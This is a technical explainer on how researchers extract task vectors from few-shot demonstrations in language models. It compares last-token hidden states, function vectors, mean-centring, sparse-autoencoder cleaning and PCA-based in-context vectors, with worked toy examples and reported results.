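# Estimators for extracting task vectors from few-shot demonstrations

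## What does it mean to turn demonstrations into a vector?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes). Take this prompt, which comes from Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*:

hot → cold, big → small, fast →

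A capable model continues with "slow", although the prompt contains no instruction to give antonyms. The two completed pairs are demonstrations, each an input with its output. "Fast" is the query, the final input, whose output the model must supply. A prompt that puts demonstrations before the query is called a few-shot prompt. "Fast →" alone is a zero-shot prompt, which doesn't specify whether the output should be an antonym, a French translation or a rhyme.

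As the model processes the demonstrations, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, and some of these reflect the task. In 2023, several groups independently found that they could save such a list and insert it while the model ran on "fast →" alone, and that the model would then often produce the antonym. The saved list is called a task vector, inserting it is called injection, and a procedure that computes the vector from demonstrations is called an estimator. Ilharco and colleagues had coined "task vector" for differences between the weights of two models, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) knowingly reused it for activations in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Here the term refers only to activations.

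Such vectors are useful in practice because they can save computation and memory. Without one, a model has to process the demonstrations again for every query or keep their activations in memory, a burden that Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-context Learning*, describe as growing quadratically with prompt length. A stored vector takes up the same space however many demonstrations went into it. Injecting a vector is also a way to control a model's behaviour. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, tried this on detoxifying sentences and turning negative sentiment positive, as well as on antonyms and capital cities.

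*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) still called the mechanism of in-context learning largely unknown. Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model's early layers compress the demonstrations into a vector θ and that the later layers apply a function f(x; θ) to the query x. If a vector extracted from the model's own few-shot activations makes the model do the task without demonstrations, that is evidence for their proposal. A vector trained to produce antonyms, for example, is much weaker evidence, because training may well find a vector that the model would never form by itself.

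### Where the demonstrations leave their trace

All the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We will assume that every word and arrow in the running prompt is one token. The model has a hidden state for each token, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an older open model often used in these experiments, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 has 80.

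Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at one token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of that layer's $j$th attention head. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

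The MLP works on one token at a time. Attention heads are what carry information between tokens. At a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each one before it, passes each of their previous-layer hidden states through two fixed matrices, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$a_{\ell j} = \sum_i c_i \, W_O W_V \, h_{\ell-1}^{(i)}$$

The index $i$ runs over the tokens so far, $c_i$ is the weight on token $i$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the head.

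The hidden state of the last arrow in the running prompt starts as the model's standard vector for an arrow, the same (apart from position) as for the two earlier arrows. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token probabilities from this state alone. Any effect of "hot → cold" and "big → small" on the prediction "slow" must therefore reach the last arrow's residual stream by then, and it can only get there through attention heads. This is why most estimators that read activations read them at the last token.

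### What an estimator has to settle

Write Z for the set of demonstrations, here {(hot, cold), (big, small)}. An estimator is a function g with

$$v = g(Z)$$

and the model itself is part of g, because someone has to run the demonstrations through it, or at least train against it. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, and Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, both set the problem up in roughly this way. The statistical word "estimator" fits because Z is a sample. Two other antonym pairs would give a somewhat different v for the same task.

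What is v an estimate of? For a single query there is a natural answer. Run the model on the full prompt, run it again on "fast →", and subtract the second hidden state of the last arrow from the first:

$$h_{\text{few-shot}} - h_{\text{zero-shot}}$$

Kwon and colleagues take this difference at the final layer as their target. Adding it back at that layer restores the few-shot prediction exactly. Adding it back at an earlier layer may not, because the last arrow in the few-shot run can still draw on the demonstrations in later layers, while the zero-shot run has no demonstrations. The exact difference also saves no computation, since computing it for "fast" requires running the demonstrations together with "fast", which the vector is meant to avoid. An estimator therefore needs to produce a vector that works for new queries.

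An estimator must first specify which activations to read. The most obvious option is the hidden state, but it is a running sum, so it also holds traces of the query, the punctuation and the position. The function vector of Todd and colleagues uses only the outputs of a small set of attention heads, chosen for their causal effect on the correct answer. Implicit in-context learning (I2CL), from Li, Xu and colleagues, uses the combined attention output and the MLP output at every layer.

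Estimators also differ in which tokens they read. Hendel and colleagues read the last arrow, but they end the prompt with a dummy query, such as "tall →", so that v cannot contain anything about "fast". *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the state vector, which also draws on the arrows inside the demonstrations. I2CL runs "hot → cold" and "big → small" separately and reads the last token of each, so neither demonstration can influence the other's activations.

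The default way to combine several readings into one vector is to average them, over prompts or over demonstrations. Liu and colleagues' in-context vectors method starts from pairs of texts, one showing the wanted behaviour and one not, and uses principal component analysis to find the main direction in which the paired states differ. Kwon and colleagues use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large entries) to fit a matrix W that takes the zero-shot state and predicts the few-shot difference. Their linear task vector, $v = W h_{\text{zero-shot}}$, changes with the query, so strictly it is g(Z, x) and not g(Z).

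Papers are hardest to compare in their use of labels and training. Every estimator here uses the demonstrations' outputs, but many also need other data or training. Hendel and colleagues need a development set with known answers to pick the layer. Todd and colleagues need correct answers to rank the attention heads. I2CL averages the demonstrations, then uses their labels to fit four scaling coefficients per layer by gradient descent. Linear task vectors need extra unlabeled queries, 256 by default.

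Some methods train the vector directly instead of computing it from activations. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a learnable in-context vector for questions about images, which consists of one vector and one weight per layer. Training moves the model's output without demonstrations towards both its own 32-shot output and the correct answer. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) does not use a few-shot run. It trains the vector to make the correct labels as probable as possible on zero-shot prompts. It would be a stretch to say this method "extracts" the task from demonstrations, since the labelled pairs serve as ordinary training data.

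The last decision is where to inject the vector and how strongly. Function vectors are added at one layer, about a third of the way up the model, at the final token. In-context vectors are added at every layer and every token, with a strength the user sets.

### Adding and replacing

There are two basic ways to inject. Addition turns the hidden state $h$ into $h + v$. Replacement discards $h$ and puts $v$ in its place. I2CL blends the two ingredients with separate coefficients, and its formula, carried over to hidden states, covers both cases:

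$$h' = \beta h + \lambda v$$

Addition sets β = 1 and uses λ as the strength. Replacement sets β = 0 and λ = 1. Setting β = 1 and λ = 0 changes nothing, so the run is plain zero-shot.

The difference matters most for what happens to the query. Under replacement, the injected state overwrites the arrow's own state in "fast →", so any token could stand there, as Hendel and colleagues remark. "Fast" is then represented only at its own token, and later layers have to retrieve it from there. If we replace the state at the very last layer with one from a prompt ending in "tall →", no layers remain to retrieve the query, and the model will answer "short" every time.

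Addition keeps the information about "fast" that is already in the arrow's hidden state. But it has its own drawback when v is a whole hidden state, as in the simplest test by Todd and colleagues, who add an average of last-token states. That average includes everything the last arrows' states have in common, whether or not it relates to the task, so the sum contains that shared part twice.

Replacing a hidden state is a form of addition in which the added vector changes with every query. Yang and colleagues, in the paper on learned task vectors, write Hendel's vector as the few-shot state for a dummy query minus the zero-shot state for the actual query. Adding this difference to the zero-shot state gives exactly the state that replacement produces. A function vector is the same for every query, so adding it can't be rewritten as replacement in the same way.

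State vectors instead replace the attention activations at the last arrow throughout the first L layers, so in those layers the arrow receives no information from the tokens before it.

### How researchers test a vector

All of this requires access to a model's activations, so the experiments run on open models. The plainest test is the zero-shot prompt: inject v while the model processes "fast →" and see whether "slow" comes out. A second test uses a shuffled-label prompt, in which the outputs are randomly reassigned:

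hot → small, big → cold, fast →

Shuffling the labels removes the antonym relation, but the prompt still shows that an answer is a single common adjective, which helps the model considerably. On six simple tasks, Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J without a vector scored 39.1% on shuffled-label prompts and 5.5% on zero-shot ones. In the shuffled-label test, a vector mainly has to supply the relation between input and output. In the zero-shot test, it also has to supply the form of the answer, so a vector that succeeds in the first test may fail in the second.

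The reference point is the accuracy of the same model with real demonstrations. Yang and colleagues, who train small transformers from scratch, count a task vector as successfully formed when performance with it comes close to few-shot performance and exceeds zero-shot performance. A single number for this is the share of few-shot gain recovered:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the vector} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{few-shot accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

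Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 40% of antonyms right without demonstrations, 80% with them and 60% with the vector. The share of the demonstrations' gain that the vector recovers is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or one half. Dividing 60 by 80 would give 75%, but this would credit the vector with answers the model gets right unaided.

The share is close to meaningless when demonstrations hardly help, because its denominator is the gap between few-shot and zero-shot performance. On Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, Li, Xu and colleagues report 51.40% zero-shot and 52.56% few-shot for Llama 2 7B, so the denominator is only about one point.

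Papers also measure accuracy differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Todd and colleagues test only on queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations. This sets the few-shot reference at 100%, so their accuracies are close to the share of the few-shot gain that the task vector recovers. Li, Xu and colleagues score a random sample of each dataset, including items that the few-shot model gets wrong. Kwon and colleagues restrict the model to the permitted labels, so random guessing would score 50% on a two-label task with balanced classes.

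The table sets out the estimators by the choices described above. "Final token" means the last arrow of the prompt.

| Estimator | Activations read, and at which token | How they become a vector | Labels or training beyond the demonstrations | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token task vector, one prompt | Hidden state at one layer; final token, after a dummy query | No combination | Development set to choose the layer | Replaces the hidden state at the same layer, final token |
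| Last-token task vector, averaged | Hidden state at one layer; final token | Mean over prompts | Correct answers, to keep only prompts the model solves | Addition at the same layer, final token |
| In-context vector | Hidden states for both texts of each pair | Principal component of the differences | None for the direction; the user sets the strength | Addition at all layers and tokens |
| Function vector | Outputs of selected attention heads; final token | Mean over prompts, then sum over heads | Correct answers, to rank heads on shuffled-label prompts | Addition at one layer, final token |
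| State vector | Attention activations in the first L layers; arrows of the demonstrations and the query | Mean, momentum step or grouping of demonstrations | No training | Replaces attention activations in the same layers, final token |
| Implicit in-context learning (I2CL) | Attention and MLP outputs at all layers; last token of each demonstration, run separately | Mean over demonstrations | Gradient descent on scaling coefficients, using the demonstrations' labels | Weighted blend at all layers and tokens |
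| Learnable in-context vector (LIVE) | None; the target is the few-shot output | Gradient descent, one vector and one weight per layer | Training set with correct answers | Addition at all layers |
| Learned task vector | None | Gradient descent | Training set with correct labels | Addition at any chosen layers and tokens |
| Linear task vector | Final-layer hidden states with and without demonstrations; final token | Ridge regression; the vector varies with the query | Extra queries without labels | Addition at the final layer, final token |

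## How well does the last token's hidden state work, alone or averaged?

In 2023, two groups injected similar hidden states into GPT-J and got very different results. Hendel and colleagues used the hidden state at the last arrow and kept most of the model's few-shot accuracy. Todd and colleagues averaged last-token states over many prompts and got 9.5% accuracy on six simple tasks, barely above GPT-J's 5.5% without a vector. Both results are probably right, since the procedures differ in at least five ways. Later work has tested only some of those differences.

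### Replacing the state of one arrow

Suppose the query is "fast". The procedure from Hendel and colleagues first runs the model on "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", where "tall" is the dummy query, and saves the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L. It then runs the model on "fast →" alone, replaces the arrow's hidden state after layer L with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers as usual.

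The dummy query keeps "fast" out of the saved state. In an ordinary few-shot run, the later layers can attend to "hot → cold", so they might not need the arrow's state at all. The separate second run prevents this because "fast" is the only earlier text they can attend to. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, but this performed poorly.

L is the only free parameter, and accuracy on the development set peaked at an intermediate layer in each model.

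The experiments covered 18 tasks, all with one-token answers. Six were algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, four were on translation, four on grammar or word meaning, and four on factual knowledge. The seven models were GPT-J, three LLaMA models (7B to 30B) and three Pythia models (2.8B to 12B). With the vector, the models kept around 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy, while the zero-shot baseline reached only 10–20%.

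The share of few-shot gain recovered is similar on average. The published figures for LLaMA 7B average out at 13% zero-shot, 76% with the vector and 84% few-shot, so the vector recovers about 89% of the few-shot gain. On single tasks the two measures can differ a good deal, as some of the GPT-J results show:

| Task (GPT-J) | Zero-shot | With the vector | Few-shot | Share of few-shot gain recovered |
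|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 16% | 100% | 86% | 120% |
| Country to capital | 19% | 72% | 80% | 87% |
| Antonyms | 43% | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| English to French | 14% | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Letter to lower case | 0% | 46% | 100% | 46% |

On antonyms, the vector keeps 87% of the few-shot accuracy but recovers only 71% of the gain over zero-shot, because GPT-J already gets 43% right zero-shot. On the next-letter task, the vector gives higher accuracy than the demonstrations. The lower-case result is odd because the same model reaches 94% when converting letters to upper case, and Hendel and colleagues don't explain it. The vector works poorly for translation out of English in the smaller Pythia models too. For English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scores 10% zero-shot, 26% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations.

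None of these runs tested the vector against a conflicting task, so Hendel and colleagues also injected the vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter (a → b) and the vector came from upper-casing (a → A), the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. It followed the vector 78% of the time when the demonstrations showed the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, and 95% of the time when the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form.

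The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations in these runs, so they evidently rely much more on the arrow's state than on them. But the list result is weaker evidence than the other two. The LLaMA models pick the first item 77% to 96% of the time with neither demonstrations nor a vector, and overwriting the arrow's state with almost anything might restore that behavior. Upper-casing and "-ing" forms don't have this problem, because zero-shot accuracy on both is essentially zero.

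One way to see what the saved state contains is to treat it as the model's final state and list the words it would make most likely. For translation from French to English, the list for LLaMA 13B includes "English" and "translate", although neither word occurs in the prompt. For capitals, the list for GPT-J is mostly cities, starting with London and Paris. So the state seems to carry some description of the rule in the first case and the kind of answer to expect in the second.

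The last token's hidden state also varies fairly little within a task. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors per task on LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. Averaging a task's vectors therefore seems like an obvious improvement.

### Averaging the states and adding the result

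Todd and colleagues tried the average before turning to their own method, and added it at the same layer they took it from. Their prompts put "Q: fast" on one line and "A:" on the next, so the last token is a colon rather than an arrow.

For antonyms, adding the average at layer 12 of GPT-J gives 24.3% accuracy, from which the researchers concluded that the average encodes the task. Across their six main tasks (antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals), adding the average gives 9.5% zero-shot accuracy, compared with 57.5% for their function vector.

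The average works much better on shuffled-label prompts, where it raises accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%, than on zero-shot prompts. With the few-shot reference at 100%, it recovers about two thirds of the few-shot gain on shuffled-label prompts and about 4% on zero-shot ones. The average must therefore contain information about the task, but something must stop that information from taking effect on zero-shot prompts.

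### Why are the two results so far apart?

Filtering queries can't explain the lower scores in Todd and colleagues' tests. They drop the queries that GPT-J gets wrong when given demonstrations, which should raise their scores if it has any effect. They also repeated their function-vector tests without the filter and found almost no change, but they don't show the same check for the layer average.

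The choice of tasks explains at most some of the gap. Both groups tested antonyms on GPT-J, and the scores were 68% and 24.3%, but Hendel and colleagues used a list of adjectives, while Todd and colleagues mixed adjectives, nouns and verbs. The bare prompts differ too. After "fast →", GPT-J already gives the antonym 43% of the time. After a prompt such as "Q: Sunday, A:", it tends to repeat the query, as Todd and colleagues show with a handful of examples, so in their tests the vector also has to counteract that tendency. No one has rerun either experiment with the other's data and prompt format, so it is hard to say how much of the gap these differences explain.

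Averaging itself doesn't seem to cause poor results. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) combines Todd's averaging with Hendel's replacement. On a knowledge task, the averaged state worked as well as real demonstrations, as long as each prompt used to compute the average had at least three demonstrations. The same method did not work well on a categorization task, so replacement doesn't guarantee success either.

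The layer matters more. Hendel and colleagues tuned it, while Todd and colleagues fixed it at layer 9 of 28 for their six-task comparison because function vectors work well there. They appear to have tested the layer average at layer 9 too, which would put the average at a disadvantage, since its own best layer seems to be elsewhere. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) repeated the baseline on GPT-J with the same six datasets and zero-shot evaluation. They got 29.2% at layer 15, three times the original figure.

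An unfavourable layer probably explains a large part of the gap between 9.5% and Hendel's results. The layer may not explain the whole increase, though, because the increase came from a separate implementation. Jorgensen and colleagues also describe the baseline only as an average of activations, and their general recipe averages over all token positions instead of just the last.

The remaining question is whether replacing the hidden state with the vector works better than adding the vector to it. A direct test would use the same vector and queries for both methods. Hendel and colleagues only replace the state, and Todd's layer-average figures all come from addition. Still, a simple argument and some indirect evidence suggest that addition does worse.

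### What an average keeps and what it cancels

Imagine a model whose hidden states have only three numbers. In a few-shot antonym prompt, the last arrow's state is the sum of three parts:

- a shared prompt part, (10, 0, 0), which is there whatever the task;
- a task part, (0, 2, 0), which is there in every antonym prompt;
- a query part, which is (0, 0, 1) for half of the queries and (0, 0, −1) for the other half.

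The individual states are then (10, 2, 1) and (10, 2, −1), and their average is (10, 2, 0). Averaging cancels the query part, as intended, though a little would remain with a finite random sample of prompts. The task and shared parts both remain because every prompt contains them, but the shared part is five times as large as the task part.

Now let the arrow in the zero-shot run on "fast →" have the state (10, 0, 1), with the same shared part and no task part. With real demonstrations it would have been (10, 2, 1), so this is the target. The possible injections give:

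| Injection | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| Replace the state with the average | (10, 2, 0) |
| Add the average | (20, 2, 1) |
| Subtract (10, 0, 0) from the average, then add | (10, 2, 1) |

Adding the average doubles the shared part. This is harmful because a transformer rescales the hidden state to a roughly standard size before each layer's components process it. The task part makes up about 20% of the target state's length, and adding the raw average reduces this to about 10%. The later layers therefore receive both the task signal and the query at half their normal strength.

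Replacing the hidden state avoids doubling the shared part. It is equivalent to adding (10, 2, 0) − (10, 0, 1) = (0, 2, −1), where the shared part cancels. Hendel's procedure in effect subtracts a baseline without anyone having to choose one.

Real hidden states don't separate this neatly. The toy model is also incomplete, because it predicts the same doubling on shuffled-label prompts, where the raw average works quite well. Perhaps those prompts contain enough other guidance that a weakened signal is sufficient.

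### Choosing a baseline to subtract

Jorgensen and colleagues turned the third row of the table into a method, which they call mean-centring. They write the activation for example $i$ as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the wanted behaviour, $\alpha_i$ its strength, $b$ an offset common to all the model's activations, and $v_i$ whatever is peculiar to the example. If the $v_i$ are independent and scatter around zero, the mean over many examples approaches $\alpha f + b$, with $\alpha$ the average strength. The mean over a sample of ordinary training text approximates $b$. Subtracting the second mean from the first leaves a multiple of $f$.

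The offset is large in some models. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then looked up the top-ranked words for each average. At layer 29, all three lists were the same, with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive" among the top five. After centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious".

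On Todd's six tasks, centring raised GPT-J's accuracy at layer 15 by 16.5 points, from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the improvement came from capitals and English to French, with small gains on the other four tasks. This is the indirect evidence about addition, since removing the shared part improved accuracy with the model, layer and queries held fixed. Centring also closed more than half the gap between the plain average and the function vector, which reached 57.5%, although the two methods were tested at different layers.

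Centring did not help at every layer, and Jorgensen and colleagues couldn't explain why. The layers that benefited weren't predictable from how far off centre their activations were, although the researchers had expected centring to help most where this offset was largest. They ran the six tasks only on GPT-J, which has a strong offset. The two Llama 2 models they measured have a much smaller offset, so centring might help less there, but they did not test this.

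The assumption about $v_i$ may also be wrong. For a task like naming capitals, every query is a country, so the query parts share a component that averaging over more prompts won't remove. This may do no harm, or even help, as long as the vector is only applied to countries.

Subtracting a mean over ordinary text also removes only what few-shot prompts share with ordinary text. Suppose 8 of the 10 units in the shared part occur in any text and the other 2 come from the layout of a few-shot prompt. Subtracting the text mean leaves (2, 2, 0), so half of what looks like the antonym signal is layout. Subtracting a mean over shuffled-label prompts would remove the layout too, but it would also remove the form of the answer, which a bare "fast →" lacks. The best baseline therefore depends on where the vector will be used. For these tasks, Jorgensen and colleagues tried only ordinary text.

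### Cleaning the average with a sparse autoencoder

Subtraction removes one known direction. In 2025, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to go further and keep only the directions that matter for the task. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a model's hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognize.

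Passing an averaged task vector directly through the autoencoder worked badly. On Gemma 1 2B, the result had more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had noticeably less effect than the original. This is partly because the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states rather than averages. In the toy example, the average is (10, 2, 0), which the model never produces because every real state has +1 or −1 in the third place.

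They therefore used the autoencoder's output only as a starting point. Their algorithm, task vector cleaning, proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the averaged vector as a list of feature weights θ.
2. Rebuild a vector from θ and add it to the arrow tokens of zero-shot prompts.
3. Measure how improbable the model finds the correct answers, and add a penalty on the total size of the weights.
4. Adjust θ by gradient descent to reduce this sum, and repeat until the number of active features has stopped changing for 50 steps.

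The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers. The second is the penalty, scaled by λ, which drives a feature's weight to zero unless the feature lowers the first term enough to offset it. A shared direction with a weight of 10 would add a large penalty, so the optimization should keep it only if it helps the model answer. The optimization uses 24 labelled pairs and takes about 40 seconds per task on Gemma 1 2B.

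Across Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect on the loss. At layer 12 of 18, the one chosen for Gemma 1 2B, the cleaned vector did about as well as the original. These results are changes in loss, not accuracy, so they can't be compared with the percentages from GPT-J.

The comparison also somewhat favors cleaning, because the cleaned vector's weights were tuned on 24 zero-shot prompts with their correct answers, while the original average was computed without any zero-shot prompts. Some of the preserved effect may therefore come from the tuning, so a cleaned vector is better described as partly extracted from hidden states and partly trained.

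The method is more convincing as a way to find out what the average contains. Some of the surviving features are what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. The one for antonyms is active on "and" in the ordinary phrase "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of these features' total activation is on the arrows. Adding just one of them to a zero-shot prompt reproduces part of the full vector's effect. Each feature usually works for only one task, though related tasks, such as translations into English, share some features.

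## What does principal component analysis of paired demonstrations extract?

Mean-centring requires choosing a baseline. *In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) avoids this choice by taking the baseline from the demonstrations. For each demonstration, it subtracts the model's hidden states for the input from those for the output, which cancels whatever the two texts have in common. The paper describes combining these differences into a single vector with principal component analysis (PCA), but the released code does this step differently and estimates something else.

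### Building the vector from pairs of texts

The method suits tasks that rewrite a text. The main example is detoxification, where each demonstration pairs a toxic sentence with a polite version. A demo notebook also has five sentiment pairs, such as "it was terrible !" with "it was awesome!". The code that Liu and colleagues released handles such pairs as follows:

1. Strip the punctuation and run the model on each text separately.
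2. Save the hidden state of each text's last token after every layer, and join these states end to end. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state gives a list of about 130,000 numbers.
3. Subtract the input's list from the output's list.
4. Combine the differences from all pairs into one list, and cut it back into one vector per layer.

The model never processes a few-shot prompt here, so it never has to infer a task from examples. The differences only reflect how the output texts differ from the input texts. That is enough for sentiment, where every pair goes from negative to positive, but not for antonyms, because no single direction turns every word into its opposite. The pair (hot, cold) gives the state for "cold" minus the state for "hot", the pair (cold, hot) gives the reverse, and the two cancel. Brumley and colleagues got some improvement on word tasks, but they used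 a different format for the pairs.

### Injection at every layer

The code adds the vector to the output of each layer's MLP, just before this output joins the residual stream. It does so at the prompt's tokens as well as the response's, although the description by Liu and colleagues mentions only the response. Let $m$ be the MLP output at one token and $\hat v$ the layer's vector, scaled to length 1. The code computes

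$$u = \frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert} + \lambda s \hat v, \qquad m' = \lVert m \rVert \, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

where λ is the strength that the user sets. The factor $s$ is 1 unless $m$ points away from the vector, in which case it rises towards 2, so the push is harder where the model is heading the wrong way.

Suppose $m$ is (0, 10), $\hat v$ is (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. Scaling $m$ to length 1 gives (0, 1), and adding $\lambda \hat v$ gives (0.1, 1). Restoring the original length gives about (1, 9.95). The MLP output has turned by about 6 degrees and its length is unchanged. A high strength can still do damage despite the rescaling. With λ at 10, the output would point almost entirely along $\hat v$ and retain little of what the MLP computed.

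The code scales each layer's vector to length 1, so at this stage only its direction matters, not the size of the original differences.

In the notebook, Falcon 7B paraphrases "Worst restaurant ever!" as "This restaurant is the worst I've ever been to." With a vector from the five sentiment pairs and λ at 0.10, it produces "This is the best restaurant ever!" The prompt already asks for a paraphrase, so the vector only has to change the sentiment.

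### What a principal component is

Imagine a model whose hidden states have only two numbers, and four demonstrations of detoxification with these differences:

(2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1)

The first number is a change towards politeness, which all four pairs share. The second might be a change in length, because two rewrites are longer than the original and two are shorter. The mean difference is (2, 0), which is the politeness change alone.

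PCA instead tries out directions. Take a direction $w$ of length 1 and give each difference a score, its dot product with $w$, which measures how far the difference extends along $w$. The first principal component is the direction with the largest sum of squared scores. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a Python toolkit that uses PCA by default, write this as

$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \lVert X w \rVert^2$$

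where each row of $X$ is one difference. Along the first axis, the four scores are all 2, and their squares sum to 16. Along the second axis they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the squares sum to 4. Directions in between give sums in between, so the principal component is the first axis.

Textbook PCA first subtracts the mean from every vector, a step called centring. Here that leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These vectors vary only along the second axis, so that axis is the principal component. Centred PCA therefore returns the direction of text length and captures no politeness.

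A short identity connects the two versions. For $n$ differences $d_i$ with mean $\bar d$,

$$\sum_i (d_i \cdot w)^2 = \sum_i \big((d_i - \bar d) \cdot w\big)^2 + n\,(\bar d \cdot w)^2$$

Uncentred PCA maximizes the left side, and centred PCA maximizes the first term on the right. The uncentred version therefore favours directions with large spread and directions close to the mean, and it finds the shared change only if the mean is large enough compared with the spread. If the differences were (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 3) and (2, −3), their squares would still total 16 on the first axis but 36 on the second. Uncentred PCA, like centred PCA, would then return text length, while the mean would still be (2, 0).

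PCA also doesn't determine the component's sign, since reversing $w$ doesn't change any squared score. In the first example, uncentred PCA can return either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and adding (−1, 0) would make the text ruder. The usual fix is to reverse the component if its dot product with the mean difference is negative. This works for the uncentred component, where the product is 2 or −2. For the centred component the product is 0, and neither sign is right because longer text isn't more polite than shorter text.

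### What the released code estimates

The code from Liu and colleagues centres the differences before finding the principal component. It then adds the mean difference back:

$$v = \bar d + w_{\text{centred}}$$

The code also fixes the sign, by making the score positive for the pair with the largest absolute score after centring. It does not compare the component with the mean. This rule makes the result reproducible, but the sign doesn't depend on which text is polite. In the example, all four pairs have the same absolute score after centring, so either sign could result.

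| Estimate | Differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) | Differences (2, 3) and (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Uncentred principal component | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | (0, 1) or (0, −1) |
| Centred principal component | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | (0, 1) or (0, −1) |
| Centred component plus mean, as in the code | (2, 1) or (2, −1) | (2, 1) or (2, −1) |

The code's result in this example is 27 degrees away from the shared change, but the error is probably much smaller in a real model. The principal component always has length 1 across all layers combined, whereas the mean difference keeps the scale of the hidden states. If the four differences were ten times as large, the mean would be (20, 0), the component would still be (0, 1), and their sum, (20, 1), would be only 3 degrees off. Differences that cover 32 layers, with thousands of numbers each, are very likely much longer than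 1.

So the released code should return something close to the mean difference, with a small contribution from the principal component, whereas in the description of the method the component is the entire vector. The same function contains a disabled line that would have replaced each difference with its PCA approximation and averaged the results. That average is exactly the mean difference, because centred scores sum to zero.

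Adding the mean back also makes the method usable with very few demonstrations. With one pair, the centred difference is zero. With two, the centred differences are $(d_1 - d_2)/2$ and its negative, so the component points along whatever the two demonstrations don't share. Most standard PCA libraries centre by default, so anyone who uses one to reimplement the method from its description could end up with this component alone, without the mean, and get a much worse vector.

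The code runs one analysis on all layers joined together, while Siddique and colleagues compute a separate component for each layer. In a joint analysis, layers with large hidden states have the most influence on the leading direction. The other layers are then assigned whatever varies with that direction, even if their own main direction is different.

### How well in-context vectors steer

Liu and colleagues report that their method outperforms both standard in-context learning and fine-tuning on safety, style transfer, role-playing and formatting. Their example detoxification command uses five pairs, Falcon 7B and a strength of 0.1. Their evaluation script scores toxicity with a classifier and also measures how closely the output matches a reference rewrite, which guards against output that is harmless but unrelated to the original.

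Brumley and colleagues ran an independent test without the request for a paraphrase, to see what the vector does by itself. They tuned the strength and the number of demonstrations for each task. These are the results for their strongest vectors:

| Measure | Detoxification, Llama 2 7B | Positive sentiment, Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the wanted behaviour, no vector | 67.2% | 23.8% |
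| Outputs with the wanted behaviour, in-context vector | 96.2% | 86.5% |
| Generation entropy, no vector | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| Generation entropy, in-context vector | 2.74 | 2.37 |

Generation entropy falls as text becomes more repetitive, so the vectors made the text considerably less fluent as they changed the behaviour. The success rates are also somewhat inflated. Brumley and colleagues scored only outputs with an entropy above 2.0, and kept a vector if at least 60% of its outputs passed. The percentages could therefore exclude up to 40% of the outputs, all badly garbled. Nonsense is also rarely toxic, which is a further problem for the detoxification results.

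These vectors came from pairs in a question-and-answer format. Plain sentence pairs, as in the original method, gave much more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering. On sentiment, results also varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations, even when the number of demonstrations and the steering strength stayed the same.

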